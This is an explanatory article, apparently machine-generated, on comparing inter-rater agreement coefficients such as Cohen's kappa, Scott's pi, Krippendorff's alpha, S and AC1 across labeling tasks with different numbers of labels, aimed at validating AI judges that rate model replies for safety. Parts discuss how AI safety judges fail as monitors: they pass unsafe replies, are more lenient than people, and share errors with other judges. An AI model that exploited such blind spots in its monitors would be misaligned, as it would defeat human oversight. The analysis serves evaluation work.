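# Comparing oversight agreement across tasks with different numbers of possible answers

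## What an agreement figure measures in AI oversight

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which raters who label the same items independently give them the same labels. In AI oversight, the items are mostly people's prompts to a language model or the model's replies, and the labels record things like whether a reply is safe, what kind of harm it could do, or how severe that harm is. Raters can be people or AI models. A language model that rates other models' outputs is called an AI judge, and developers usually compare its labels with people's labels on a sample of items before relying on it for the rest.

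Readers compare agreement figures from different tasks. Suppose an AI judge gives the same label as a person on 85% of replies when the choice is between safe and unsafe, and on 70% when the choice is among eight kinds of harm. Someone deciding where to drop human review needs to know on which task the judge deserves more trust. It may be the safe/unsafe task, but the two percentages don't establish this, because a judge that guessed at random would match a person far more often with two labels than with eight.

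### The labels raters choose from

The label set is the list of answers a rater may give, and its size is k. Many oversight tasks have k = 2. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six AI judges answer six yes-or-no questions about each reply, including whether it refused the request and whether it was safe. The judges also labeled each user query as safe, dual-use (the request could serve harmless or harmful ends) or unsafe, so k = 3 for that task.

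Lists of harm categories are longer. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of harmful prompts in Arabic, uses twelve hazards defined by the industry consortium MLCommons, from violent crimes to defamation. In preference tasks, raters choose the better of two replies, sometimes with a tie as a third option. In multiple-choice tests of AI models, the labels are the answer options. Severity scales run from mild to serious. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), for example, people and AI judges gave scores from 1 to 5.

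Some of these label sets are ordered. On a severity scale, 3 versus 4 is a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. Better, tie and worse also form an order. Safe, dual-use and unsafe do too if they stand for degrees of danger, but less clearly if "dual-use" marks a separate kind of request with its own handling rules. Fraud, privacy violation and hate speech have no order, so no wrong choice among them is closer than another. With two labels, order doesn't matter because there is only one way to disagree.

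### From a table of 100 replies to kappa

In a hypothetical example, a person and an AI judge each label the same 100 replies safe or unsafe. They both label 40 replies unsafe and 45 safe. Only the person labels another 5 unsafe, and only the judge labels the remaining 10 unsafe.

| | AI judge: unsafe | AI judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: unsafe** | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| **Person: safe** | 10 | 45 | 55 |
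| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Observed agreement, written A, is the share of items on which the two labels match, here (40 + 45)/100 = 0.85. Some AI papers call this exact match. The table's row and column totals give the raters' base rates, which are how often each rater uses each label. The person labels 45% of items unsafe, and the judge labels 50% unsafe.

Now shuffle the judge's 100 labels at random across the replies. The judge still says unsafe 50 times, but its labels no longer have anything to do with what the replies contain. On average half of the person's 45 unsafe replies will still draw an "unsafe" from the judge, which makes 22.5 matches, and half of the 55 safe ones will draw a "safe", which makes 27.5. So 50 of the 100 labels match anyway. This is the chance agreement, E:

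E = (0.45 × 0.50) + (0.55 × 0.50) = 0.50

Agreement above chance could have reached 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, and it did reach 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35. Cohen's kappa is the second number divided by the first:

kappa = (A − E)/(1 − E) = 0.35/0.50 = 0.70

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, show that the best-known coefficients share this form, (A − E)/(1 − E). Each is 1 at full agreement, 0 when the raters match as often as chance predicts, and negative when they match less often. The coefficients differ in how they define E. Cohen's kappa calculates it from each rater's own base rates, as above, and the next section covers the alternatives.

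"Chance" in this formula is a reference point and doesn't imply that the person labelled replies at random. Artstein and Poesio note that the assumption of independent raters behind E has drawn a good deal of criticism. Kappa is also not the share of replies on which the raters agree. The judge in the table has a kappa of 0.70 but matched the person on 85 replies out of 100, so comparing its kappa with an observed agreement of 70% on eight harm labels means comparing two different quantities.

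Base rates also limit how high kappa can go. The judge labeled 50 replies unsafe and the person labeled 45, so they had to disagree on at least five. With these totals, A can't exceed 0.95 and kappa can't exceed 0.90.

A, E and kappa do not depend on the direction of the errors. Swapping the 5 and the 10 in the table leaves all three unchanged, but the judge then passes 10 of the 50 replies that the person finds unsafe, rather than 5 of 45. That is a large difference for someone using the judge as a filter. It is not rare for a judge to be more permissive than a person. In a comparison of AI judges with clinicians, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports that all four judges were more permissive than the stricter clinician.

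### People with people, people with AI, AI with AI

An agreement figure also depends on who the two raters are. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement for all three pairings of raters on one yes/no label, which records whether a given chatbot reply breaks a given rule. The benchmark tests whether chatbots encourage emotional dependence, flatter users or pass themselves off as human.

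| Pairing | Compared on | Observed agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 90 replies | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| Person and AI judge (Claude Opus 4.6) | the same 90 replies, two people each | 86.7% | 0.71 |
| AI judge and AI judge (three pairs) | 89,866 replies | 74.3–86.4% | 0.49–0.72 |

The first row is the human reference agreement, the agreement people reach with each other on the same items with the same labels. The second row's kappa of 0.71 between person and judge looks good here largely because two people reached only 0.76.

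The closeness of those two rows should be read with some caution, because each person labelled only 30 replies and their individual kappas with the judge ran from 0.43 to 0.86. In a second study with 180 new replies, people agreed with each other at 0.73 and with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.65, but with GPT-5.4 at only 0.44. Huang and colleagues had also revised the wording of their rules until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading, which plausibly gave Claude an advantage.

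The human agreement used as a reference varies with the pair of raters. In the medical study, the author and one clinician gave the same label to 47 of 50 items, a kappa of 0.88, but the two independent clinicians reached only 0.47 with each other. A judge would need much higher agreement to match the first pair than the second.

Agreement between AI judges can't be used as a measure of their agreement with people. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports both figures for a task in which raters sort replies by the policy each reply follows. Three versions of one AI judge, differing only in their prompts, agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.75. The final automated labels matched a human rater's on 72 of 105 replies, a kappa of 0.56. One would expect high agreement among variants of one model whether or not the model had understood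 the task.

### Agreement is not accuracy

The table of 100 replies doesn't record which ones were unsafe. Suppose that 15 of the 45 replies that both raters passed contain dangerous instructions in technical language neither recognised, and that the other 70 matching verdicts are correct. A is still 0.85 and kappa is still 0.70. Exactly one rater is right on each of the 15 replies where they differ, so their average accuracy is 70% plus half of 15%, or 77.5%.

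The same arithmetic limits two raters' average accuracy to at most (1 + A)/2, however many labels there are, because they can't both be right when they disagree. For the judge in the opening example and the person it was compared with, that means at most 92.5% on safe/unsafe and 85% on the eight harms. Agreement doesn't guarantee a comparable minimum, because both raters may be wrong when they agree. If each item has one right answer, low agreement therefore proves that at least one rater is making mistakes, but high agreement doesn't rule out mistakes. Artstein and Poesio illustrate this with two witnesses to an event who share a prejudice.

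How much this matters depends on how often raters make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work it out for two models that judge the same true-or-false claims. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

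If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the weaker model repeats every error of the better one, this rises tenfold to 5%, with no change in either model's accuracy. Across 15 open-weight models, pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of false claims on average, after an adjustment for the models' bias towards "yes".

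Some of this shared error can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues present each claim with its opposite, for instance that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller. Two models that accept both statements certainly share an error. But if both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they are just as wrong, and their answers look like ordinary agreement.

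Those were factual claims, and safety labels may behave differently. Still, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that errors overlapped heavily in a task closer to oversight, where judges pick the better of two replies. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

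People and AI judges can share errors too, and the usual way of producing reference labels doesn't catch them. For *SalamahBench*, two annotators labelled each model reply and a third person settled their disagreements. If both mislabelled a reply in the same way, it never reached the third person and entered the reference set with the wrong label. Any AI judge that makes the same mistake scores a match.

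### What moves the figure besides the raters

The number of labels in a task, their order, and how unevenly the raters use them can each change an agreement figure, even when the raters stay equally good.

Two raters who pick labels uniformly at random agree on 50% of items with two labels, 33% with three and 12.5% with eight. In the opening example, the 85% agreement with two labels is therefore 35 points above uniform guessing, and the 70% with eight labels is 57.5 points above it. With more labels, raters also have to make finer distinctions, which gives them more opportunities to disagree. The two annotators of *SalamahBench* agreed on 85.8% of 1,440 replies when they rated safety with two labels and on 78.1% of the same replies with three. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also fell from 0.71 to 0.60, so the difference remained after that correction.

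Observed agreement counts only exact matches, so it ignores how far apart two answers are on an ordered scale. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators rated prompts on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful, and when they differed, they mostly chose neighbouring points. Observed agreement treats these disagreements the same as those between opposite ends of the scale. Some coefficients distinguish them by weighting each disagreement by its distance.

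Uneven use of the labels raises chance agreement even when k stays the same. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two raters who each use one label for 95% of items and the other for 5%. They would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly below chance. Milder cases appear in published safety work. *MHSafeEval* (2026) tests language models as counsellors, and its AI judge and one human annotator agreed on 86.8% of harmful/not harmful labels. Agreement between people and Claude Opus 4.6 in *EUDAIMONIA* was almost the same, at 86.7%, but kappa was 0.71 there and 0.33 in *MHSafeEval*. These kappas imply chance agreement of about 0.54 in *EUDAIMONIA* and about 0.80 in *MHSafeEval*. Two raters would reach 0.80 if each used the same label for about 89% of items.

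## Choosing a definition of chance agreement

Each formula for E, the chance agreement in (A − E)/(1 − E), rests on a different assumption about how raters guess. The choice affects comparisons between tasks because only some formulas include the number of labels, k.

### What a guessing rater does

In the formulas below, pⱼ is the share of items that one rater labels j, qⱼ is the other rater's share, and mⱼ is the average of the two. Σ means the sum over all labels.

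The simplest guesser picks every label equally often. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein built their coefficient S on this idea in 1954:

E = 1/k

Several statisticians later arrived at S independently, so it also goes by the names Brennan–Prediger coefficient, free-marginal kappa, G-index and, with two labels, PABAK.

Scott's pi (1955) starts from how often the raters actually used each label. Its guesser follows the average of the two raters' base rates:

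E = Σ mⱼ²

Cohen's kappa (1960) has a separate guesser for each rater, who follows that rater's own base rates:

E = Σ pⱼqⱼ

Fleiss' kappa (1971) is for three or more raters. Despite its name, it extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, and Artstein and Poesio blame the name for much confusion in later papers. E is again Σ mⱼ², where mⱼ is now label j's share of all the raters' labels. A becomes the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over the items. If two of three raters call a reply unsafe and the third calls it safe, one of the three pairs agrees, so the reply counts as 1/3. With two raters, Fleiss' kappa equals Scott's pi.

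Krippendorff's alpha also pools everyone's labels. For unordered labels, imagine all n labels in an urn, nⱼ of them with the name j, and draw two without putting the first one back. They match with probability

E = Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1)/(n(n − 1))

Scott's pi defines chance agreement as the probability that two labels drawn at random from both raters' pooled labels match, with the first label returned to the pool before the second is drawn. Krippendorff's alpha doesn't return the first label, and this is the only difference between the two measures when there are two raters and both labelled every item.

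AC1, which Kilem Gwet proposed in 2008, has a less obvious formula:

E = Σ mⱼ(1 − mⱼ)/(k − 1)

The formula is easier to read as the product of 1/k and Σ mⱼ(1 − mⱼ)/(1 − 1/k). The idea is that raters guess on only some of the items and pick all labels equally often when they do, which produces a match 1/k of the time. The second factor estimates how often they guess. It is 1 if the raters use all the labels equally and 0 if they give every item the same label. This answers an objection that Gwet raises against Scott's pi in *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, that some agreements may well happen by pure chance "but certainly not all of them".

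### Two neurologists and 149 patients

Warrens (2012), in *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S*, reprints a classic table in which two neurologists judged whether 149 people had multiple sclerosis. Here it is as counts:

| | Second: certain | Second: probable | Second: possible | Second: doubtful or no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First: certain** | 38 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 44 |
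| **First: probable** | 33 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 47 |
| **First: possible** | 10 | 14 | 5 | 6 | 35 |
| **First: doubtful or no** | 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| **Total** | 84 | 37 | 11 | 17 | 149 |

The labels have an order, but the calculations here treat every disagreement alike. The neurologists agreed on the label for 64 of the 149 people, so A = 64/149 = 0.430.

Scott's pi uses each label's share of the two neurologists' 298 combined ratings. The shares are 0.430, 0.282, 0.154 and 0.134 (the first equals A by coincidence). Their squares add up to 0.306, so pi = (0.430 − 0.306)/(1 − 0.306) = 0.178. The other coefficients are calculated in the same way. The last column shows what would have happened if the form had offered a fifth label, such as "cannot tell", that neither neurologist chose.

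| Coefficient | E | Value with four labels | Value with an unused fifth label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott's pi (and Fleiss' kappa) | 0.306 | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, unordered | 0.303 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.280 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| S | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.287 |
| AC1 | 0.231 | 0.258 | 0.310 |

With four labels, AC1 is about 45% higher than pi on identical data. Someone comparing pi from one task with AC1 from another could mistake this gap for a difference between the raters.

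Two features of the table produce the spread, and the first is uneven use of the labels. If the raters together use all k labels equally, Σ mⱼ² equals 1/k, and pi, S and AC1 all have the same E. As use becomes less even, Σ mⱼ² grows, which raises E for pi and does not change E for S. E for AC1 is (1 − Σ mⱼ²)/(k − 1), so it falls. Pi therefore never exceeds S, and S never exceeds AC1. The gap can be very large when the labels are strongly skewed. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), for example, reports a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846 for the same yes/no answers.

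The neurologists also used the categories at different rates. The second called 84 people certain cases and the first only 44. Two raters guessing at such different rates would match less often than two guessing at the average of those rates, so kappa has a lower E than pi. Kappa is never below pi, and the two are equal only if both raters have the same base rates.

Neither feature is prominent in the earlier table of 100 replies, where the person called 45 unsafe and the AI judge 50. All the coefficients for that table lie between 0.699 and 0.701, so the choice of definition hardly matters when there are two labels used about equally often.

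### Labels that nobody uses

Adding the fifth label raised both S and AC1 by 0.05, although no one's answer about any patient changed. These are the only two coefficients in the table whose formulas include k. As the number of unused labels grows, E shrinks towards zero for both coefficients, so they approach the observed agreement of 0.430.

Scott made this criticism of S in 1955, and Zwick repeated it in 1988. Artstein and Poesio add that S would reward researchers for designing very fine-grained label sets if most of the labels never occur in real data. According to Warrens, De Mast replied in 2007 that the criticism seems misguided. Warrens also reports De Mast's broader position that, in a statistical model of how raters classify items, S is the only measure of agreement with some justification, while kappa measures how well one rater's label predicts the other's. Gwet argues that adding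 dummy labels to raise a coefficient is malpractice, and that changing the statistic doesn't fix a rigged design.

That answer covers cheating, but in AI oversight labels can go unused even when nobody is cheating. A team may adopt a standard list of twelve hazards and then test its judge on a sample in which only seven occur. If the form for the 100 replies had offered "dual-use" as a third label and neither rater had used it, S would be 0.775 instead of 0.70, AC1 would be 0.80, and kappa would still be 0.70.

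Counting an unused label can still be reasonable. If raters considered "dual-use" for each reply and always rejected it, they could have disagreed by using it. If they never considered it, they were in effect choosing between two labels. The agreement table is identical in both cases, so choosing k requires knowledge of the task.

How much depends on that decision is easy to work out. Going from k to k + 1 labels without any change in the answers raises S by

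(1 − A)/(k(k − 1))

For the 100 replies, where A is 0.85, adding an unused third label raises S by 0.075. For a judge with 70% agreement on eight harm labels, adding an unused ninth label raises S by only 0.005. The problem is serious for short label sets and nearly negligible for long ones, unless a large part of the list is unused. An analyst in doubt can calculate S twice, once with the full list and once with only the labels that at least one rater used.

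Some papers report the square root of S, called Perreault and Leigh's Ir. For the neurologists, Ir would be 0.49, higher than their uncorrected agreement of 0.43. A correction for chance should not raise the figure. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators*, conclude that S is almost always the more reasonable choice.

### Did the raters know the base rates?

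Brennan and Prediger proposed a rule in 1981 for choosing between S and kappa. According to Warrens, they recommend kappa when the base rates are fixed, meaning that raters know them before they start, and S when the base rates are free, meaning that at least one rater can use each label as often as seems right.

Telling raters to flag the ten most dangerous replies out of 100, or that exactly half the replies are unsafe, would fix the base rates. But most oversight tasks ask for a separate verdict on each reply and set no quota, so under the rule, S is the right choice for them.

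Artstein and Poesio aren't persuaded, because even if raters don't know the distribution of labels in advance, the analyst can estimate it afterwards from the labels they chose, as pi and kappa do. This seems right, but it shows only that base rates are available for calculating E, not that they describe how an unsure rater would guess. A rater who called 90% of replies safe may have done so because 90% were safe, and may still be equally likely to guess either label on the difficult ones.

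S has a weakness too, because it ignores base rates and can therefore be high even when raters use the labels very differently. Warrens attributes this point to Hsu and Field.

### Alpha is not Cohen's kappa

Some guides wrongly treat alpha and Cohen's kappa as interchangeable for two raters. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, calls alpha "mathematically equivalent" to Cohen's kappa when two people label every item with unordered labels. *Applying Reliability Metrics to Co-Reference Annotation* described the two as equivalent as early as 1997.

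The 1997 argument shows how the mistake arises. Krippendorff defines alpha as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Observed disagreement is 1 − A and expected disagreement is 1 − E, so alpha simplifies to (A − E)/(1 − E), which is also the formula for kappa. But E is defined differently in the two formulas, because kappa keeps the two raters' base rates separate and alpha pools them.

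For two raters with unordered labels and no gaps, alpha is Scott's pi with a small-sample correction. If N is the number of items, the exact relation is

alpha = pi + (1 − pi)/(2N)

In the neurologists' table, the correction puts alpha 0.003 above pi, while kappa is 0.027 above alpha. With more patients and the same pattern of answers, alpha would move closer to pi, but kappa would still be higher because the neurologists differ in how often they give each answer.

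*DeepSurvey* (2026), which compares an AI judge with human experts, correctly notes that unordered alpha and Fleiss' kappa differ only in how they handle finite samples.

The size of the correction is a minor point of dispute. Zhao and colleagues warn that alpha can be very high in samples of 20 items or fewer, while Gwet finds the adjustment almost insignificant for samples of about ten items or more. By the formula above, the correction adds at most 0.05 with ten items, unless pi is negative. That could push a borderline result over a threshold, but a sample of ten has much more serious problems.

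Confusing kappa with alpha does little harm if the raters have similar base rates. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), for instance, compares a kappa of 0.83 with a minimum of 0.80 that it sets for alpha. With agreement that high, the two raters' base rates can't be far apart, so alpha would probably be almost as high. The risk is greater when a strict person and a lenient judge agree only moderately.

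### Simulations with more labels and more skew

Formulas show which way each coefficient moves. To measure how far, Quarfoot and Levine (2016), in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, simulated eight raters scoring 100 items on scales with 4 to 11 points. They drew the first rater's scores from one of six distributions, from piled up at both ends of the scale to bunched near the bottom. They then scattered the other seven raters' scores around the first rater's in one of six patterns, from close agreement to pure guessing. They ran each combination 500 times.

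Quarfoot and Levine wanted a coefficient that doesn't change unless the scatter between raters changes. Fleiss' kappa fell far short of this on the nine-point scale. With one fixed pattern of close agreement, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.94 depending on the distribution of scores, and with each of the other four patterns, excluding guessing, it varied by 0.35 to 0.65. Alpha gave almost the same results. For the same five patterns, AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scales, varied by only 0.05 to 0.13, and S was similarly steady.

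They had seen the problem in their own data. Eight experts had rated 12 geometry problems on 14 traits, including how likely a problem was to give students a positive view of mathematics. On that trait, Fleiss' kappa, alpha and a third coefficient of the same family were between 0.17 and 0.20, while S was 0.61 and AC2 was 0.71. The study was too small to estimate any of these values precisely, with standard errors often around 0.2, but all five coefficients were calculated from the same scores.

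These results favour S and AC2 only if the reader accepts the test. When nearly all items deserve a low score, raters whose errors are as large as before have more trouble telling the items apart. Artstein and Poesio hold that reliability means being able to tell categories apart, and on that view a coefficient should fall. The guessing condition also favoured S, because seven of the eight simulated raters guessed uniformly, which matches the assumption behind S. In that condition S stayed between −0.09 and 0.09, but it can be much higher when guessers prefer one label. For example, two raters who label replies at random but say "safe" 95% of the time have a kappa of 0, an S of 0.81 and an AC1 of about 0.90.

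Quarfoot and Levine used numerical scales and penalised each disagreement by its squared distance, so their figures don't apply directly to a list of harm categories. But their finding about scale length matters for any comparison of scales. In three of the patterns, adding points to the scale raised all five coefficients, because the scatter between raters grew more slowly than the scale. In two patterns where the scatter grew in proportion to the scale, the coefficients stayed roughly level. S and AC2 behaved like the other coefficients here, even though they are steady under skew.

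Zhao and colleagues covered unordered labels. They ranked 23 coefficients from highest to lowest by comparing formulas, then checked eight of them by simulation. They simulated two, five or nine labels and 12 sample sizes from 10 to 2,000 items, with 5,000 random tables for each combination and 180,000 in total. With two labels, 2,000 items and base rates between 45% and 55%, they found no statistically significant difference between S, pi, kappa, alpha and AC1. From that baseline, adding labels raised S and AC1 rapidly while the others lagged behind. More skew lowered pi, kappa and alpha, raised AC1 and left S unchanged.

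Kappa was higher in the simulation than expected from the formulas. Random tables often pair a rater who says yes 80% of the time with one who says no 80% of the time, which lowers kappa's expected chance agreement (E) and so raises kappa. Real raters seldom differ that much. Random tables also have no true level of agreement, so the simulation can rank the coefficients from highest to lowest but can't show which is closest to the truth.

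### An experiment with known reliability

A controlled experiment from 2022, which Zhao and colleagues summarise, used a reference standard to measure how much of the raters' agreement was genuine and how much came from chance. The researchers regrouped individual raters' labels into 384 labelling sessions. For each session, they calculated observed agreement and six chance-corrected coefficients, including kappa, pi and alpha.

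Observed agreement was the best predictor of true reliability, with an r² of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The r² was 0.31 for kappa, pi and alpha, and the other chance-corrected coefficients fell in between. Kappa, pi and alpha were also related to how evenly the raters used the labels (r² of 0.29), although evenness was unrelated to true reliability. Their estimates of chance agreement, E, tended to be higher in sessions with less real chance agreement, which is the opposite of what a correction needs, though the correlation was weak (r² of about 0.15).

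This is the most direct evidence against kappa and related measures, and it deserves weight, but it supports only limited conclusions. A high r² shows only that two figures rise and fall together, so a measure that was always 15 points too high would still predict true reliability perfectly. And if true reliability is the agreement that remains after removing lucky matches, then observed agreement is true reliability plus luck, so a strong correlation between the two is not very surprising.

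Krippendorff would also dispute that alpha should measure agreement. According to Zhao and colleagues, he separated reliability from agreement in an earlier published exchange and accepted that alpha does not measure agreement. They read this as a damaging concession. But if alpha is supposed to show whether labels distinguish between items, its sensitivity to uneven labels may be intended. That sensitivity may also be useful in oversight, because a judge that calls every reply safe will agree with people on most replies from a well-behaved model, even though nobody would want to rely on it.

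Finally, the experiment comes from a group that had been criticising kappa and alpha since 2013. That doesn't make the results wrong, but a replication by researchers with no stake in the dispute would help. The group doesn't recommend relying on observed agreement alone. Zhao and colleagues advise reporting at least two measures, choosing those whose faults do the least harm in the situation at hand.

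### What speaks for each choice

Pi and alpha suit a team that wants to know whether its labelling instructions work no matter who applies them. Artstein and Poesio recommend both measures for this purpose because they count differences in raters' habits fully as disagreement. Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing labels, which is useful when each person in a large pool labels only some of the replies.

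Kappa is suited to measuring agreement between two particular raters. Artstein and Poesio explain why it is higher than pi with the example of two stock analysts, an optimist and a pessimist. These two agree less often than like-minded analysts would, but their advice is more convincing when they do. An AI judge is also a particular rater, because the same model will label all the remaining items. But a developer who worries about leniency may not want a coefficient that partly discounts it. Another reason to choose kappa is that many published studies use it. The difference between kappa and pi is usually small, and it shrinks with more raters. In one study with 18 raters, Artstein and Poesio found no difference beyond the third decimal place.

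S is the easiest measure here to understand and the only one that depends only on A and k, so it is useful for showing how the number of labels alone affects a figure. It requires a defensible count of the labels, and it can overstate agreement beyond chance when raters heavily favor one answer.

AC1 stays close to observed agreement when one label dominates. For that reason, *ragR* (2026), a software package for testing systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, reports AC1 beside kappa. Its documentation also notes that kappa is undefined if both raters give every item the same label, while AC1 still has a value. But that value is 1, even if the raters didn't read the items. Like S, AC1 depends on k, and it is never lower than S, so it is tempting for anyone who wants a high score. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this partly explains its growing popularity.

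For a comparison between tasks, a sensible default is to report kappa or alpha on both tasks with S beside it, and to choose these coefficients before anyone has seen the results. The Arabic safety benchmark *SalamahBench* shows why one coefficient may not be enough. When its two annotators went from two safety labels to three, their kappa fell by 0.11, but S falls only from 0.72 to 0.67. The falls differ because the two coefficients define chance agreement, E, differently. For S, E drops from 0.50 to 0.33. For kappa, the published values imply a drop only from about 0.51 to 0.45, because the annotators used the three labels unevenly. More than half of the fall in kappa therefore depends on whether a guessing annotator is assumed to use the three labels equally or in the proportions the annotators actually used.

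## Checking whether the number of labels explains a difference

To estimate how much the number of labels alone changes an agreement figure, an analyst needs a model of how imperfect raters choose labels. The simplest model gives a formula for kappa that is simple enough to work out by hand. Real raters depart from the model's assumptions, sometimes enough to reverse the result.

### Two raters who make random errors

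Suppose every item has one correct label, and each of the k labels is correct equally often. Two raters each choose the correct label with probability a, their accuracy. In the fallible-rater model, the raters err independently, and a rater who errs is equally likely to pick any of the k − 1 wrong labels.

Both raters are right with probability a². Both are wrong with probability (1 − a)², and in that case they pick the same wrong label one time in k − 1. Observed agreement is therefore

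A = a² + (1 − a)²/(k − 1)

Each rater uses all the labels equally often, so E = 1/k, and kappa equals S. Putting A and E into (A − E)/(1 − E) and simplifying gives

kappa = ((ka − 1)/(k − 1))²

The expression inside the square, (ka − 1)/(k − 1), is the rater's corrected accuracy. It is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for a rater who is always right.

A rater with corrected accuracy c produces the same pattern of labels as someone who knows the answer to a share c of the items and picks at random for the rest. Two such raters both know the answer to c² of the items, and they agree on all of those. On the other items at least one of them is guessing, so they match 1/k of the time. The chance correction removes exactly those matches, which leaves a kappa of c². If the raters differ in accuracy, kappa is the product of their two corrected accuracies.

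The table shows two raters who are each right 85% of the time.

| Labels (k) | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Corrected accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.745 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.734 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.728 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.725 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Limit for very large k | 0.7225 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Kappa rises by 0.23 from the top row to the bottom, while observed agreement falls by about 0.02. In this model, therefore, the correction for chance makes kappa depend on the number of labels.

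Whether the correction is appropriate depends on what "equally good" means. Being right 85% of the time is harder with ten labels than with two, where a coin flip would be right half the time. If corrected accuracy stays at 0.70 instead, kappa is 0.49 for any number of labels, and observed agreement falls from 0.745 with two labels to 0.541 with ten. Holding accuracy constant is better for estimating how many wrong labels a judge will produce, while holding corrected accuracy constant is better for measuring how much the judge can tell about the items.

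### From kappa back to accuracy

In *Detecting Sequential Patterns and Determining Their Reliability With Fallible Observers*, Bakeman and colleagues (1997) applied Gardner's more general 1995 version of this model to people who record behaviour using a fixed list of codes. They found that equally fallible observers had lower kappas with few, unequally common codes than with many, roughly equally common ones. They concluded that no single value of kappa "can be regarded as universally acceptable".

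The formula can be turned around to show what accuracy a given kappa implies:

a = (1 + (k − 1)√kappa)/k

A kappa of 0.49 implies an accuracy of 85% with two labels, 80% with three, 76% with five and 73% with ten.

This is a problem for fixed quality bands. Bakeman (2022), in *KappaAcc*, cites one set from 1981 that calls kappas of 0.40 to 0.60 fair, 0.60 to 0.75 good and higher values excellent. Bakeman objects that it ignores the number of labels. By the formula, raters who are 85% accurate would have fair agreement with two labels and good agreement with five. Excellent agreement would require about 93% accuracy with two labels, but only 88% with ten.

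*KappaAcc* describes a program of the same name. The user enters an agreement table, and the program counts the labels and averages the two raters' base rates to estimate how common each label really is. It then looks for the accuracy at which two simulated raters, equally accurate on every label, would reach the observed kappa. In Bakeman's example, two observers made 120 judgments with five labels and agreed on 69% of them, for a kappa of 0.61. The program estimates their accuracy at 82%. The formula above gives the same result because the five labels were about equally common. The program is the better tool when some labels are much more common than others. Bakeman suggests 85% or 90% accuracy as a reasonable goal but admits that any cutoff is arbitrary.

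The number of labels matters most when there are few of them. In the table, going from two labels to five raises kappa by 0.17, and no further increase can add more than 0.06. Bakeman likewise reports that the number of labels matters little above five. Under the model, raters who are 85% accurate have a kappa of 0.69 with eight harm categories and 0.70 with twelve, so a larger difference in kappa between two such lists needs another explanation.

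Corrected accuracy also explains why Ir, the square root of S, can be higher than the raters' observed agreement. *Reliability of Nominal Data Based on Qualitative Judgments* (Perreault and Leigh, 1989) introduced Ir, which equals one rater's corrected accuracy in the fallible-rater model. That accuracy need not be lower than the agreement between two raters.

A single kappa can't show which of two raters is better. With two labels, a kappa of 0.49 could come from two raters who are each 85% accurate, or from a perfect rater and one who is 74.5% accurate. Agreement between people can help distinguish these cases. In the *EUDAIMONIA* study of chatbot rules, people reached a kappa of 0.76 with each other and 0.71 with the AI judge. If the people are equally accurate and no rater's errors are related to another's, each person's corrected accuracy is √0.76, or 0.87, and the judge's is 0.71/0.87,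 or 0.81. With two labels, these correspond to accuracies of about 94% for a person and 91% for the judge.

### Errors concentrated on one confusable label

Real errors are rarely spread evenly. A rater may mistake fraud for a privacy violation but would hardly mistake it for hate speech. To allow for this, let C be the probability that two raters who both err on an item choose the same wrong label. Observed agreement becomes

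A = a² + (1 − a)²C

If errors are spread evenly across the wrong labels, C is 1/(k − 1). If raters only ever confuse each label with one other label, C is 1. With two labels there is only one way to be wrong, so C is always 1 and the assumption of evenly spread errors always holds.

For accurate raters, C makes little difference because they seldom err on the same item. Suppose ten equally common labels form five pairs, and raters confuse labels only within a pair. At 85% accuracy, kappa is 0.72, compared with 0.69 if errors were spread evenly over the other nine labels. At 60% accuracy, it is 0.47 instead of 0.31, and converting 0.47 back into an accuracy with the formula gives 71%. Concentrated errors therefore make kappa rise even faster as labels are added.

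There is evidence that AI models' errors are far from evenly spread across the wrong answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, asked open-weight models each test question eight times and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. For two sizes of Qwen3, they matched 61–77% of the time on questions with four options and 59–77% on questions with ten. Evenly spread errors would match 33% and 11% of the time. Switching on the models' reasoning mode, with nothing else changed, raised the match rate by 12 to 18 percentage points on these tests. However, both answers came from the same model, and two different raters may be drawn to different wrong answers.

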